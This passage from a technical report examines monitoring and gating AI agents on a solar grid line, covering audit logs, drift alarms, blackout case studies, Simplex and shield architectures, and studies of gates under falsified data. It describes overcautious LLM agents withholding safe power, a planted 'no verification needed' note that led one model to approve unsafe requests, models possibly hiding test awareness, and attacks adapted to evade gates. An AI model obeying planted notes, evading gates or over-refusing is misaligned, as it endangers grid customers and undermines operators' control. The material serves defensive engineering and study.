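However, the hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues with 28 false or missing entries in a log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software exposed all 28. Each of the solar company's units can store the commands it receives, which would provide a second record. A program could compare the two records every night. A command that appears only in the agent's log probably got lost on the way. One that appears only in the unit's log means that the agent's log is incomplete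 or that somebody else sent the command.

The second record also determines what the company can prove. Suppose the company claims that the gate approved every limit that reached a unit in May. Under Zhao's rules, a single unapproved limit contradicts the claim, provided the gate's log is complete. To support the claim, the company needs an independent record of every limit that reached a unit. If it has lost an hour of the gate's log and found no violation elsewhere, the claim is undecidable, and auditors should report the lost hour as a separate fault. Zhao hasn't tested the method on real agents, but the logic also applies to a narrow controller.

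### Detecting sudden faults and slow drift

The simplest runtime check is a fixed limit. For example, a program can raise an alarm when the voltage exceeds 1.05, or when it differs from the agent's prediction by more than 0.006. Fixed limits catch sudden faults quickly but are slow to catch drift. If new solar units make every prediction slightly too low, each error may be small enough to stay under the limit.

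CISA suggests that operators start with fixed limits and move on to statistical methods as they gain experience. A standard method for drift is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small errors until their total is too large to be chance. Let eₜ be the measured voltage minus the predicted voltage at decision t, in thousandths of the nominal voltage. The sum starts at zero, and after each decision the program calculates

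Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − k)

A CUSUM test raises an alarm when its running sum Sₜ exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k makes the sum fall back towards zero while the predictions are good. Engineers usually set k to half the drift they want to detect.

Suppose the errors on the solar line normally average 0, with a standard deviation of 2, and the company wants to detect a drift of 2. It chooses k = 1 and h = 10. The predictions become too low from the third decision in this run:

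| Decision | Error eₜ | Sum Sₜ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 7 | 3 | 8 |
| 8 | 4 | 11: alarm |

None of the errors comes near the fixed limit of 6, but CUSUM raises the alarm about 20 minutes after the drift begins. If errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the methods compare as follows:

| Test | Average decisions before a false alarm | Average decisions to detect a drift of 2 |
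|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 6 | 740 | 44 |
| CUSUM, h = 10 | 940 | 10 |
| CUSUM, h = 16 | 19,000 | 16 |

Raising h from 10 to 16 delays detection by about six decisions, but extends the time between false alarms from less than five days to about three months. This looks worthwhile for the solar company, because a drift of 0.002 isn't dangerous by itself. However, errors under the same clouds tend to be in the same direction, so false alarms will be more frequent than the table indicates. The company should try different thresholds on last year's readings before choosing one. It also needs a second sum for predictions that are too high.

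CUSUM doesn't show whether the line, a sensor or the agent has changed. It works for both narrow controllers and LLM agents, as long as something predicts the result of each action. A waterworks could apply it to the difference between predicted and measured cloudiness after dosing.

### Whether the response comes in time

An alarm prevents harm only if the whole response finishes within the process safety time:

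detection time + decision time + actuation time < process safety time

Actuation is the physical response, such as reducing a unit's output. Suppose the transformer at the head of the solar line can carry an overload for 10 minutes without damage. The auditing program waits for two high readings in a row, so that one faulty reading doesn't trigger a shutdown. An engineer needs 4 minutes to decide, and reducing the output of all the units in steps takes 2 minutes.

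| Arrangement | Detection | Decision | Actuation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading every 5 minutes, engineer decides | 10 | 4 | 2 | 16 minutes: too late |
| Reading every 5 minutes, automatic decision | 10 | 0 | 2 | 12 minutes: too late |
| Reading every minute, engineer decides | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 minutes: in time |

With readings every 5 minutes, an overload that starts just after one reading goes unnoticed for 5 minutes and unconfirmed for 10. Even if the engineer were removed from the process, the response would still be 2 minutes late. More frequent readings allow a response in time and keep a person in charge, but with only 2 minutes to spare. If the engineer is on the phone and takes 7 minutes to decide, the response is again too late.

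The company has 60 seconds to recover from an overvoltage. Waiting for a second reading would lengthen the automatic recovery from 40 to 50 seconds, which is still within the limit. No engineer could reliably make the decision in the remaining 10 seconds.

Real grid failures can be faster still. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in the first European blackout caused by overvoltage. No AI system was involved, but the timing shows how quickly such a fault can spread. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European transmission operators, gives the following sequence:

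| Time | Event | Seconds since the first event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect in Granada | 0 |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz | 19 |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect across several provinces | 20 |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe | 22 |
| 12:33:21 | Alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are out | 24 |

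According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, voltages had begun to rise at many points at 12:32:00, so operators had less than a minute before the first of these disconnections. Spain had shunt reactors, which pull the voltage down and could have helped. About 58% of their capacity was in use at 12:32, but staff had to switch in the rest by hand and didn't have time. The panel recommends automatic switching.

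A fast response also has to address the right problem. The automatic defence plans in both countries worked as designed, but they were designed mainly for a shortage of generation, which makes the grid's frequency fall. They couldn't stop a chain of overvoltage disconnections. pv magazine reports that operators also couldn't see in real time how far the generators' voltage support fell short of what the system needed. An auditing program for the solar agent could fail in the same way if it checked every command but not the voltage at the worst-placed house.

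There were also slower warning signs. ENTSO-E dates the first significant voltage variations to 10:30, and the first of two periods of oscillation began half an hour before the collapse. Operators damped the oscillations, but their measures raised the voltage. The solar company could divide the work similarly, with its engineers handling drift and shrinking safety margins, which leave time to think, and an automatic system handling overvoltages.

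### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate auditing program produces mostly false alarms when unsafe actions are rare. The solar agent makes 200 decisions a day, and 1 in 1,000 is unsafe. If a program checking its proposals detects 90% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones, it will raise about two false alarms a day and one correct alarm every five or six days.

- Unsafe proposals per day: 200 × 0.001 = 0.2
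- Real alarms per day: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18
- False alarms per day: 199.8 × 0.01 ≈ 2
- Share of alarms that are real: 0.18 / (0.18 + 2) ≈ 8%

An engineer would see about two false alarms a day and a real one every five or six days. With eleven false alarms for every real one, many people would start to dismiss the alarms. CISA warns that false alarms distract operators and lead to further mistakes, and advises them to compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of real ones.

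| Change to the check | Real alarms per day | False alarms per day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 2.0 | 8% |
| It detects every unsafe proposal | 0.20 | 2.0 | 9% |
| It raises false alarms on 0.1% of safe proposals | 0.18 | 0.2 | 47% |
| Two independent checks must agree | 0.16 | 0.02 | 89% |
| It sees only actions that have passed the gate | 0.018 | 2.0 | 0.9% |

Reducing false alarms helps much more than improving detection, which makes little difference. Requiring two checks to agree before flagging a proposal looks best in the table, but the pair would miss 19% of unsafe proposals instead of 10%. If both checks read the same sensors, they would also tend to make the same mistakes, so the benefit would be smaller than the table shows.

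The last row shows a problem for a company with a good gate. Once the gate has removed nine out of ten unsafe proposals, fewer than one in 100 of the remaining alarms is real. The danger has fallen, but the engineer still sees almost as many alarms as before.

The disruption from a false alarm depends on the response. If each alarm automatically puts the units at 40% until the next decision, two false alarms affect about seven minutes of a 12-hour day. The company can easily tolerate that, and no engineer has to judge alarms under time pressure. A waterworks can't stop dosing chlorine twice a day as a precaution, so it needs a more accurate check or a fallback controller that keeps dosing.

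Over 100 days, the solar company's program would raise about 18 real alarms and 200 false ones, and would miss two unsafe proposals. Reviewers can find those two later by recalculating the voltages from the full record. They can then adjust the check and test the new version on all 20,000 decisions.

### What review after the event does better

A runtime audit can itself fail without anyone noticing. This happened in North America on 14 August 2003, in a blackout that affected about 50 million people. It began in Ohio, in the area of a utility called FirstEnergy. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the failure of the alarm software, which was conventional and involved no AI:

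| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalls, and operators receive no further alarms |
| 14:41 | The main server fails, and its programs move to the backup server |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails too, because the stalled alarm software moved with them |
| 15:05 | The first of three major power lines fails |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server, and its self-test finds every program running, but the alarms remain frozen |
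| 15:32 and 15:41 | The second and third lines fail |
| 15:42 | A control-room operator tells the IT staff that the alarms aren't working |

The widespread blackout began a few minutes after 16:00. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, finds that more than 90 minutes passed before operators began to suspect the alarm software. Until then, they took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well. When a neighbouring utility called about a line fault, an operator dismissed the information as wrong or irrelevant. Charts on the control-room wall kept printing, but the pens drew flat lines at the last valid reading.

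The backup server did not protect against a common-cause failure because it ran the same stalled program. The self-test shows that checking whether an auditing program is running is not enough to monitor it. The solar company should regularly send a fake overvoltage through the whole alarm chain, labeled so that it does not reach the units. If no alarm appears, the units should go to 40%.

A faster alarm would have helped that afternoon, but the task force also found causes that no alarm could have revealed. The first of the three lines to fail was carrying only 44% of its rating, so it was not overloaded. Investigators went to the sites and found evidence that all three lines had touched overgrown trees. They checked three years of outage records to rule out older damage. They also read in notes from inspection flights in 2001 and 2002 that many trees and bushes needed clearing.

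A review can also find patterns across sites. In the Iberian case, data from two makers of solar equipment showed that rooftop systems tended to disconnect when the voltage on the transmission grid rose. Grid operators couldn't see most of these small systems, and a single household would have noticed only that its own panels had stopped. The solar company might also find that the agent makes most of its mistakes on lines with one type of unit. If each line produces one unsafe proposal every five days, the company might need months to notice this pattern on one line but only days across 50.

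Reviews differ in how far they go in assigning responsibility. After three months, the 2003 task force put much of the blame on FirstEnergy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. ENTSO-E's panel explains the technical causes and leaves liability to the national authorities. Leaving liability to others may make companies more willing to share data, but another body must then decide who should pay.

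Review after an event takes time. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) records that the panel started work two weeks after the blackout, published a factual report in October 2025 and released its final report in March 2026, almost 11 months after the event. More than 75 experts worked on the October report, using over 300 gigabytes of data, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* notes that the October report didn't yet analyse the root causes. The solar company shouldn't leave an agent in control while it waits for such answers. It can switch to the fallback program first and investigate afterwards.

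Reviewers also depend on records that people made before they knew what would matter. A FirstEnergy operator's log has an entry at 14:14 about the loss of alarms, but the task force couldn't tell whether the operator wrote it then or added it later. If the entry dates from 14:14, somebody knew of the problem almost an hour before the first line failed. An automatic time stamp in a hash chain would have shown when the entry was written.

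### Who should do the auditing

The operator has to carry out the runtime audit, because it has the live readings and the authority to stop the agent. It may be less suited to reviewing its own failures afterwards, because it has an interest in what the review finds. The solar company, for example, would rather attribute an overvoltage to a cloud than to a manager who ignored a month of alarms.

The vendor knows the model better and can compare many customers' sites. But it has a product to sell and may lack the plant data that would show a fault. If it also writes the only log of the agent's actions, nobody else can check whether the log is complete. A contract can require the vendor to announce every model update and hand over its records after an incident.

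An outside assessor has less reason to protect either company. ENTSO-E, for instance, chose two experts from grid operators that the blackout had not affected to lead its panel. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, go further and propose embedded assessors, independent evaluators who work inside an AI developer with access similar to an employee's. They describe two early examples:

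- **Anthropic, March 2026:** One person from METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents, and found several unknown vulnerabilities.
- **OpenAI, July and August 2026:** METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating the agents in the Hugging Face incident. They could neither question the model involved nor get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data.

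These were short visits to AI developers, so they provide little evidence about how well such assessors would work at a utility. The METR visit does suggest that an outsider can quickly find weaknesses that the staff have missed. Nuclear power and food production have used on-site inspectors for much longer. At the solar company, an assessor could send a fake fault through the alarm chain without warning, compare the agent's log with the units' logs, and ask engineers how they handled the last ten alarms.

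Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and a clear route for taking serious concerns to the board or the government. They acknowledge that this takes staff time and risks exposing trade secrets or legal problems. A permanent assessor for one solar line would be excessive, but several utilities that use the same agent could share an assessor. A company that keeps the same model version all season needs fewer visits than one whose vendor updates the model every month.

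### How far to trust an agent's stated reasoning

An LLM agent often writes out its reasoning before it acts, which gives auditors a written explanation that a narrow controller can't provide. If the solar agent wrote at 13:04 that it was ignoring house 31 because its sensor seemed faulty, a reviewer would know to inspect that sensor first.

A model's stated reasoning may leave out what drove its decision. For example, the 2026 research on evaluation awareness suggests that a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Stated reasoning that reveals a problem is therefore useful evidence, but finding no problem in it is only weak evidence that none exists.

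Reviewers can test a stated reason by changing the input it refers to. Suppose the agent wrote that it reduced unit 12 to 70% because house 31 was at 1.048. Engineers could replay the decision 20 times with that reading and 20 times with 1.010, leaving everything else the same. If the agent reduces the limit in 18 of the 20 runs with each reading, the reading at house 31 probably wasn't the reason. This test works only if the company has kept the full inputs and the exact model version. Engineers can also use it on a narrow controller, which has no stated reasons but may depend on an input nobody expected.

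The volume of text is another difficulty. At two minutes per decision, reading a year of the solar agent's reasoning would take more than 2,400 hours, which is more than a full-time job. OpenAI's investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The solar company could use a second language model to pick out passages for an engineer to read, but a model from the same family as the agent may fail to flag the agent's bad arguments.

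In runtime auditing, the company can let what the agent writes trigger an intervention but not prevent one. If the agent writes that it plans to get around the gate, the auditing program should stop it, even when the proposed limit looks safe. If the agent writes that a voltage of 1.06 is only a sensor error, the program should still send the units to 40%, and an engineer can check the sensor afterwards.

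## Checking each action before it takes effect

A runtime audit detects an unsafe output limit by its effect on the voltage, so the overvoltage has already begun when the alarm sounds. On the solar line, automatic recovery within 40 seconds prevents damage, but the unsafe action still reaches the grid and counts against the pass mark.

Other hazards leave even less time, such as the overvoltages that spread across Spain within seconds in April 2025. Many Spanish wind and solar plants hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power in fixed proportion to the power they feed into the grid. ENTSO-E found that when these plants changed their output quickly, the voltage changed quickly too. An AI agent could have the same effect by sending new limits to many solar units at once. Some actions, such as pumping badly treated water to customers, can't be reversed at all.

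For these hazards, an operator needs an action gate and a fallback controller that takes over when the gate refuses a command.

A gate can check whether the agent has permission for an action, what the action would do physically, or both. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a permission check for software agents that compares each tool call with a written policy and refuses the call if the policy service is unavailable. Uchibeke, who works for the company that develops the system, reports that attackers succeeded 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy and in none of 879 attempts under a restrictive one. A permission check would stop the solar agent from using a forbidden tool, but it would still allow a 100% limit on a bright afternoon, because the agent has permission to set limits. To stop that command, the gate has to calculate the resulting voltage.

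### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have used untrusted controllers behind a trusted one since the 1990s, in a design called the Simplex architecture. It has three parts: an advanced controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simpler fallback controller, and a decision module that chooses between them. On the solar line, these would be the AI agent, the program that applies the 40% limit, and the gate. In each control period:

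1. The advanced controller proposes an action.
2. The decision module predicts where the action would take the plant by the end of the period.
3. If the plant would stay safe throughout, and the fallback controller could still keep it safe afterwards, the module passes the action on.
4. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over until the plant is well clear of danger.

The third step depends on whether a state is recoverable, meaning that the fallback controller can take over from it and keep the plant safe from then on. A safe state may not be recoverable. For example, if the voltage is 1.049 and rising by 0.001 per second, it is still inside the band but will leave it in about a second, and the units need 20 seconds to reduce their output. A module that waited for 1.05 would switch too late. If the plant starts in a recoverable state and the module applies the rule correctly, every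 period also ends in a recoverable state, so the plant never becomes unsafe.

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, used this design in a simulated local grid to control the voltage of a solar inverter, which converts a solar panel's output to alternating current. Their advanced controller was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and the fallback was a conventional voltage controller.

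To decide quickly, their module uses a barrier certificate, which is a function h of the plant's state that is negative in every unsafe state. Engineers have to prove that, with the fallback controller in charge,

dh/dt ≥ −σ(h)

where σ is an increasing function with σ(0) = 0. As h gets closer to zero, the fastest rate at which it may fall also shrinks to zero, so h can't become negative. The module then predicts h one period ahead for the proposed action and switches to the fallback controller if

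predicted h − λ ≤ 0

where λ is the largest possible error in the prediction. It also switches if the plant could leave its normal operating range within one period, because λ is only valid inside that range.

The module returns control to the neural network when the plant is far enough inside its normal range and h ≥ m × η × |dh/dt|, where η is the length of a period and m is a number the engineers choose. At its current rate of change, h would then stay above zero for at least m periods. This rule keeps control from jumping back and forth. It doesn't affect safety, because the module can always switch again.

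Damare and colleagues first tested a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the module switched after 127.4 periods on average, and the voltage would have exceeded its limit after 130.2. Each period lasted 3.2 milliseconds, so the module switched about 9 milliseconds before the limit would have been exceeded, and the method gave up little performance for safety.

In 300 ordinary runs, the neural network never triggered the switch, and it settled the voltage faster than the fallback controller. But a search of 100,000 starting states for each of three grid layouts found 19 altered inputs that made the network break the voltage limit when it ran alone. The decision module prevented all 19 violations. Ordinary tests could easily have missed such rare failures, which is a good reason to check each action of a learned controller, even one that has tested well.

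The proof doesn't cover measurement noise or uncertainty about how the plant behaves. The decision module also has to be fast. It ran inside the grid simulator, while the neural network ran on a distant computer and its commands arrived one period late. A three-period connection delay to the module's switch would have used up the whole margin.

In the original Simplex design, operators have to trust both the decision module and the fallback controller. Mehmood et al. (2021) describe a variant that checks and stores sequences of commands and is meant to guarantee safety even if the fallback controller is unverified. The solar company has little need for this, because engineers can easily verify a program that applies a fixed 40% limit.

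### When the solar line has to switch

The company's 60-second limit concerns damage. To keep the voltage inside the band at all, the gate has to switch earlier. A cautious rule assumes that the voltage keeps rising at its fastest rate until recovery is complete:

switching voltage = 1.05 − fastest rise per second × recovery time in seconds

| Arrangement | Fastest rise per second | Recovery time | Switching voltage |
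|---|---|---|---|
| The sun may come out, and the control room sends the 40% command | 0.001 | 40 seconds | 1.010 |
| The sun may come out, and each unit acts on its own reading, taken every second | 0.001 | 21 seconds | 1.029 |
| The gate has already allowed for full sun, so only demand can change | 0.0002 | 40 seconds | 1.042 |

With the first arrangement, the line would spend many sunny afternoons at 40%. The third wastes much less energy, and the company can use it because the agent sets limits rather than exact outputs. Before approving a set of limits, the gate can calculate what the voltage would be if the clouds cleared and every unit produced as much as its limit allowed. If that voltage is acceptable, sunshine alone can't cause an overvoltage before the next decision.

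### Safety shields

A safety shield also checks an AI system's actions, but a program derives the shield's rules from a safety requirement and a rough model of the plant. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre water tank. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

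The program finds every situation from which the worst inflow and outflow the model allows would force a violation. In operation, the shield blocks any action that could lead to one of these situations.

For the tank, the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. An open valve can add 6 litres in three seconds, which would bring 93 litres to 99 but 94 litres to the forbidden 100, so an alarm at 99 litres would be too late. At low levels, the shield opens the valve until the tank holds 4 litres, because a closed valve could let 3 litres drain before it may open again.

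Engineers can place a shield before or after the AI system. A shield placed before the system gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, which suits a narrow learned controller that can only pick from the list. A shield placed after the system replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. This is the better choice for an LLM agent, which might ignore a list in its instructions. It also works with a finished controller whose developers knew nothing about the shield.

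A shield interferes less than a Simplex switch. If the solar agent proposed 90% for a unit and the highest safe limit were 70%, a shield could apply 70%, while a Simplex gate would set it to 40%. Alshiekh and colleagues also suggest that the AI system rank several actions, so that the shield can carry out the highest-ranked safe one.

A controller that learns behind a shield may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, because the shield always replaces them. The company therefore shouldn't remove the shield after a year without incidents, since the shield may have prevented them.

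The guarantee also depends on the rough model being accurate. If a faulty valve let in 3 litres per second, the shield would still allow it to be opened at 93 litres, and the level could reach 102.

### Testing actions on a model of the grid

*TwinGridShield* describes a gate for language-model agents that control a power grid. The agent has no password for the equipment, so every command must pass through the gate. The agent can propose only four actions: changing a generator's output, opening a line, disconnecting some demand, or doing nothing. The gate checks that the command has the right format and refers to real equipment. It then applies the command to a copy of the grid's current state and calculates the resulting power flows.

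The gate releases the command only if the grid stays connected, no line exceeds its rating (the most power it can safely carry), generators stay within their limits, and customers don't lose too much supply. Otherwise, it blocks the command, and a person or a separately certified controller receives a list of the violated limits.

The experiment used a small standard grid model with 14 connection points, or buses. A random generator proposed the actions, and it picked an unsafe one in 421 of 500 trials that represented an attack (84%). Because the proposals were random, the experiment provides no evidence about how easily an attacker can mislead a real language model.

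| Check before release | Unsafe actions released |
|---|---|
| None | 421 |
| Command format | 421 |
| Filter for suspicious text | 210 |
| Power-flow model | 0 |

Checking the format had no effect, because every unsafe command was correctly formatted. The power-flow check took less than half a millisecond in 95% of cases, which was fast enough for a grid of this size.

The experiment used the same power-flow model to decide which actions were unsafe and to run the gate, so its result of zero confirmed only that the software followed its own rules. A second experiment gave the gate wrong information about the grid and measured how many unsafe actions it accepted.

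| Size of error | Demand measured wrongly, in either direction | Line ratings too optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 30.1% |

If the records list a line at 100 megawatts but it can carry only 80, the gate approves a flow of 90, which overloads the line. Errors in the ratings did more harm than errors in demand because the rating errors were all in the same direction, while the demand errors partly cancelled out. An operator could leave a larger margin below each rating, but the gate would then reject more safe actions.

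The solar company couldn't use this gate unchanged. The gate's simplified calculation ignores voltage, and the gate tests one action at a time, so it can miss a harmful sequence of actions.

### When the agent and the gate share the same bad data

If a gate relies on the agent's own data, an error in that data can lead the agent to propose a wrong action and the gate to approve it, which is known as a common-cause failure.

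*Agreement Is Not Assurance*, by Qianxue Xia of the University of Arkansas, measures how much protection is lost. The study simulates a distribution line with 123 buses and 26 solar systems, using the solar company's voltage band of 0.95 to 1.05. In each of 1,654 cases, a group of solar units asks to feed in more power. Xia deliberately made the cases difficult by keeping them close to the upper limit. Safe requests would bring the highest voltage to between 1.04 and 1.0495, and unsafe ones to between 1.0505 and 1.065.

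Like a real operator, the simulated operator can't see the true voltages, so it estimates them from a few sensors, reports from the solar units, forecasts of demand and records of the network. A conventional gate adds the predicted effect of the request to this estimate and runs statistical tests for bad data. When no data were falsified, it approved only 3% of unsafe requests and rejected 3% of safe ones. In the main attack, an intruder falsifies the reports from the solar units. This is a realistic concern, since a 2025 security study that Xia cites found 46 vulnerabilities in the products of three major makers of solar equipment.

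Xia's alternative gate also reads four smart meters, which the intruder doesn't control. For each meter, it requires that

measured voltage + predicted rise ≤ 1.05

Suppose false reports show a voltage of 1.035 at house 31, and the proposed limits would raise the voltage there by 0.010. A gate that relies on the reports predicts 1.045 and approves the limits. If an independent meter at the house shows 1.044, the same calculation using that reading gives 1.054, and the gate rejects the limits.

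The gate chooses the meters where it predicts the largest voltage rise. It doesn't choose them by highest estimated voltage, because an intruder who falsified the estimate could steer it away from the house in danger. As a last check, it carries out a quarter or half of the request and compares the measured change with the prediction.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved with false data | Safe requests rejected with honest data |
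|---|---|---|
| Agent's own data, with tests for bad data | 95% | 3% |
| Same, with a safety margin of 0.5% | 71% | 51% |
| Same, with a safety margin of 1% | 22% | 100% |
| Same, after asking the solar units for new readings | 94% | 3% |
| Independent meters, used only to check the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Independent meters, used to recalculate the voltage | 3.2% | 21% |
| Same, with a partial trial of the request | 3.1% | 22% |

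The independent meters accounted for most of the improvement, provided the gate used their readings to recalculate the voltage. A stricter margin helped much less and blocked far more safe requests. With 147 unsafe requests in this part of the study, the 95% confidence interval for the 3.1% figure is 1.3% to 7.3%.

The meter check rejected 22% of safe requests, but every safe request in the study was within 1% of the voltage limit. It rejected 56% of the safe requests within 0.25% of the limit and only 1% of those between 0.75% and 1% away. On a line that usually runs well below its limit, the check would reject few safe requests.

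Increasing the number of meters from one to sixteen cut the share of unsafe requests the gate approved from 19% to 0.2%, but raised the share of safe requests it rejected from 11% to 37%. Rejections rose because each extra reading is another chance for a measurement error to cross the limit. More accurate meters reduced both error rates.

Xia also fed the same four readings into the conventional estimate. When both methods had settings meant to reject 10% of safe requests, the improved estimate approved 32% of unsafe requests and the direct check approved 8%. The estimate averaged the true readings with the false ones and corrected only about a sixth of the error. Giving the solar units' reports very little weight reduced the share of unsafe requests it approved to 10%, but the operator has to know in advance which data to distrust.

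#### Attacks adapted to each gate

An intruder who knows how a gate works can attack it more effectively. Xia let the simulated attacker choose the best available attack for each gate, then tested those attacks on new cases. At first, 87% of unsafe requests got past the gate with independent meters. It calculated the predicted rise partly from the solar units' reported output, so false reports could still make the rise look too small. Xia then based the calculation on the limits the operator had sent instead.

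After this correction, the adapted attack got 20% of unsafe requests past the independent gate. An attack adapted to the conventional estimate with the same meter data got 78% through. The independent gate approved 1.7% of the more dangerous requests, those that would exceed the voltage limit by more than 0.5%, compared with 43% for the estimate. These figures apply to a fixed list of attack types, and a more inventive attacker might find others.

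#### Mistakes in the records

Common-cause failures can happen without an attacker. Power lines usually have three live wires, called phases, and the network records list which one each solar unit uses. When the records named the wrong phase, the conventional gate approved 42% of unsafe requests. Independent meters and a partial trial reduced that share to 12%.

The meters helped less here because the gate relies on the same records as the agent to work out which phase each meter is on. A clerical mistake in those records may therefore mislead both the gate and the agent, even when the meter is independent of a hacked solar unit. The partial trial can reveal such mistakes, but only if the step is large enough to stand out from measurement noise.

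### Whether language models check for themselves

Xia also had three language models make the decision: Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Each could run the estimate, predict the effect of a request, read independent meters and try part of the request before approving, reducing or rejecting it. For comparison, a simple script relied on the estimate. The table shows how many unsafe requests ended in an overvoltage.

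| Who decides | False data | False data and a note that no verification is needed | Wrong phase in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script, no gate | 29 of 29 | 29 of 29 | 13 of 23 |
| Haiku, no gate | 0 of 29 | 2 of 29 | 4 of 23 |
| Sonnet, no gate | 0 of 29 | 1 of 29 | 1 of 23 |
| Opus, no gate | 0 of 29 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 23 |
| All three models, with the independent gate | 0 of 87 | 0 of 87 | 1 of 69 |

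Without being told to, the models read the meters in at least 89% of episodes and noticed that the readings disagreed with the estimate. Xia had expected the models to fail as the script did. But one sentence planted in the data made Haiku approve two unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one unsafe request after reading twelve meters, all in the wrong place.

Putting the checking rules in the models' instructions didn't clearly help. With these instructions and wrong phase records, the three models caused one, four and two overvoltages, and the differences are too small to be statistically significant. The models were also overcautious. In safe cases, they allowed only 68% to 76% of the extra power, while the script behind the gate allowed 96%.

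In a further trial, Haiku and Sonnet could call the gate as a tool. Haiku called it in 93% of episodes and Sonnet in all of them. Requiring the gate's approval didn't reduce overvoltages, because the gate had wrongly approved nearly all the requests that caused the remaining ones. The requirement did stop every overvoltage by a script that never consulted the gate, but it also blocked all of that script's safe requests.

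The solar company should make the gate compulsory, because it can't predict whether the next model version or a planted note will stop the agent from checking. Once an agent uses the gate reliably, giving the gate better evidence will help more than giving the agent stricter instructions. All three models came from one developer, so other models may behave differently, and each model faced only 50 cases per condition.

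### The combined failure rate on the solar line

An unsafe action reaches the grid if the agent proposes it and the gate misses it:

rate of unsafe actions on the grid = rate of unsafe proposals × share of them that the gate approves

The solar agent makes 1 unsafe proposal in 1,000 decisions. With a gate that misses 3.1% of unsafe proposals, the rate of unsafe actions taking effect is 0.001 × 0.031, or 3.1 in 100,000 decisions. This is below the pass mark of 1 in 10,000 (10 in 100,000).

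| Gate and condition in Xia's study | Share missed | Unsafe actions per 100,000 decisions | Average interval on the solar line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent meters, false data | 3.1% | 3.1 | 161 days |
| Independent meters, wrong phase in the records | 12% | 12 | 42 days |
| Independent meters, adapted attack | 20% | 20 | 25 days |
| Conventional estimate with meter data, adapted attack | 78% | 78 | 6 days |
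| Agent's own data, false data | 95% | 95 | 5 days |

Only the first row meets the pass mark. The gate in the last row leaves the line almost as exposed as no gate would.

The table illustrates the value of independent evidence, but it doesn't predict failure rates in the field, because Xia's requests were all close to the voltage limit and most of the rates come from simulated attacks. On an ordinary day with unfalsified data, even the conventional gate missed only 3%.

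The company can still use these rates to work out how much bad data a conventional gate could tolerate. Suppose it misses 95% of the unsafe proposals that result from shared bad data and 3% of the others. If c is the share that result from bad data, the gate meets the pass mark only if

0.95c + 0.03(1 − c) ≤ 0.10

which means that c can be at most 7.6%. If more than about one unsafe proposal in 13 comes from data that the gate also trusts, the company fails its own standard, however good the gate is at catching the rest.

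Bad data can also make the agent propose unsafe actions more often. The rate of 1 in 1,000 comes from simulations with correct data. If false readings made 20 of a day's 200 proposals unsafe, a gate that missed 95% of unsafe actions would let 19 through, compared with fewer than one on average for a gate that missed 3.1%. The company should measure how often the agent and the gate fail on the same case, because multiplying their separate average failure rates would not reveal such days.

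### Setting up the gate

To find common causes, engineers can list everything the agent and the gate both use, and look for a separate source for the gate.

| Shared input | How both can go wrong | Separate source for the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Voltages reported by the solar units | A false or frozen reading hides an overvoltage | The company's own meters on a separate link |
| Output reported by the solar units | Both underestimate how far the output can still rise | The limits that the company last sent |
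| Network records | Both place a unit on the wrong phase or the wrong side of a switch | A small trial step and the measured change in voltage |
| Language model | Both accept the same misleading note | A power-flow calculation that reads no text |

According to Xia, reading a smart meter on demand takes minutes, while the solar agent makes a decision about every three and a half minutes. The company would therefore probably need a few dedicated voltage meters that report within seconds. A trial step also changes the real voltage, so the company has to count any overvoltage the step causes.

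The company must also decide what happens after a rejection. In *TwinGridShield*, a rejected command leaves the grid as it is. But on the solar line, the previous limit may no longer be safe because demand has fallen. The gate should test the previous limit too, keep it if it passes, and otherwise set the units to 40%. It should repeat this test every few seconds even when the agent proposes nothing, because a gate that only checks proposals can't detect when the agent has failed to make one. The units should also go to 40% if the gate stops responding.

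This makes unnecessary rejections tolerable. If 40 of the day's 200 decisions are close to the voltage limit and the gate wrongly rejects 22% of them, it makes about nine unnecessary rejections a day. Even if each one kept the units at 40% until the next decision, the line would lose part of its output for about half an hour in a 12-hour day.

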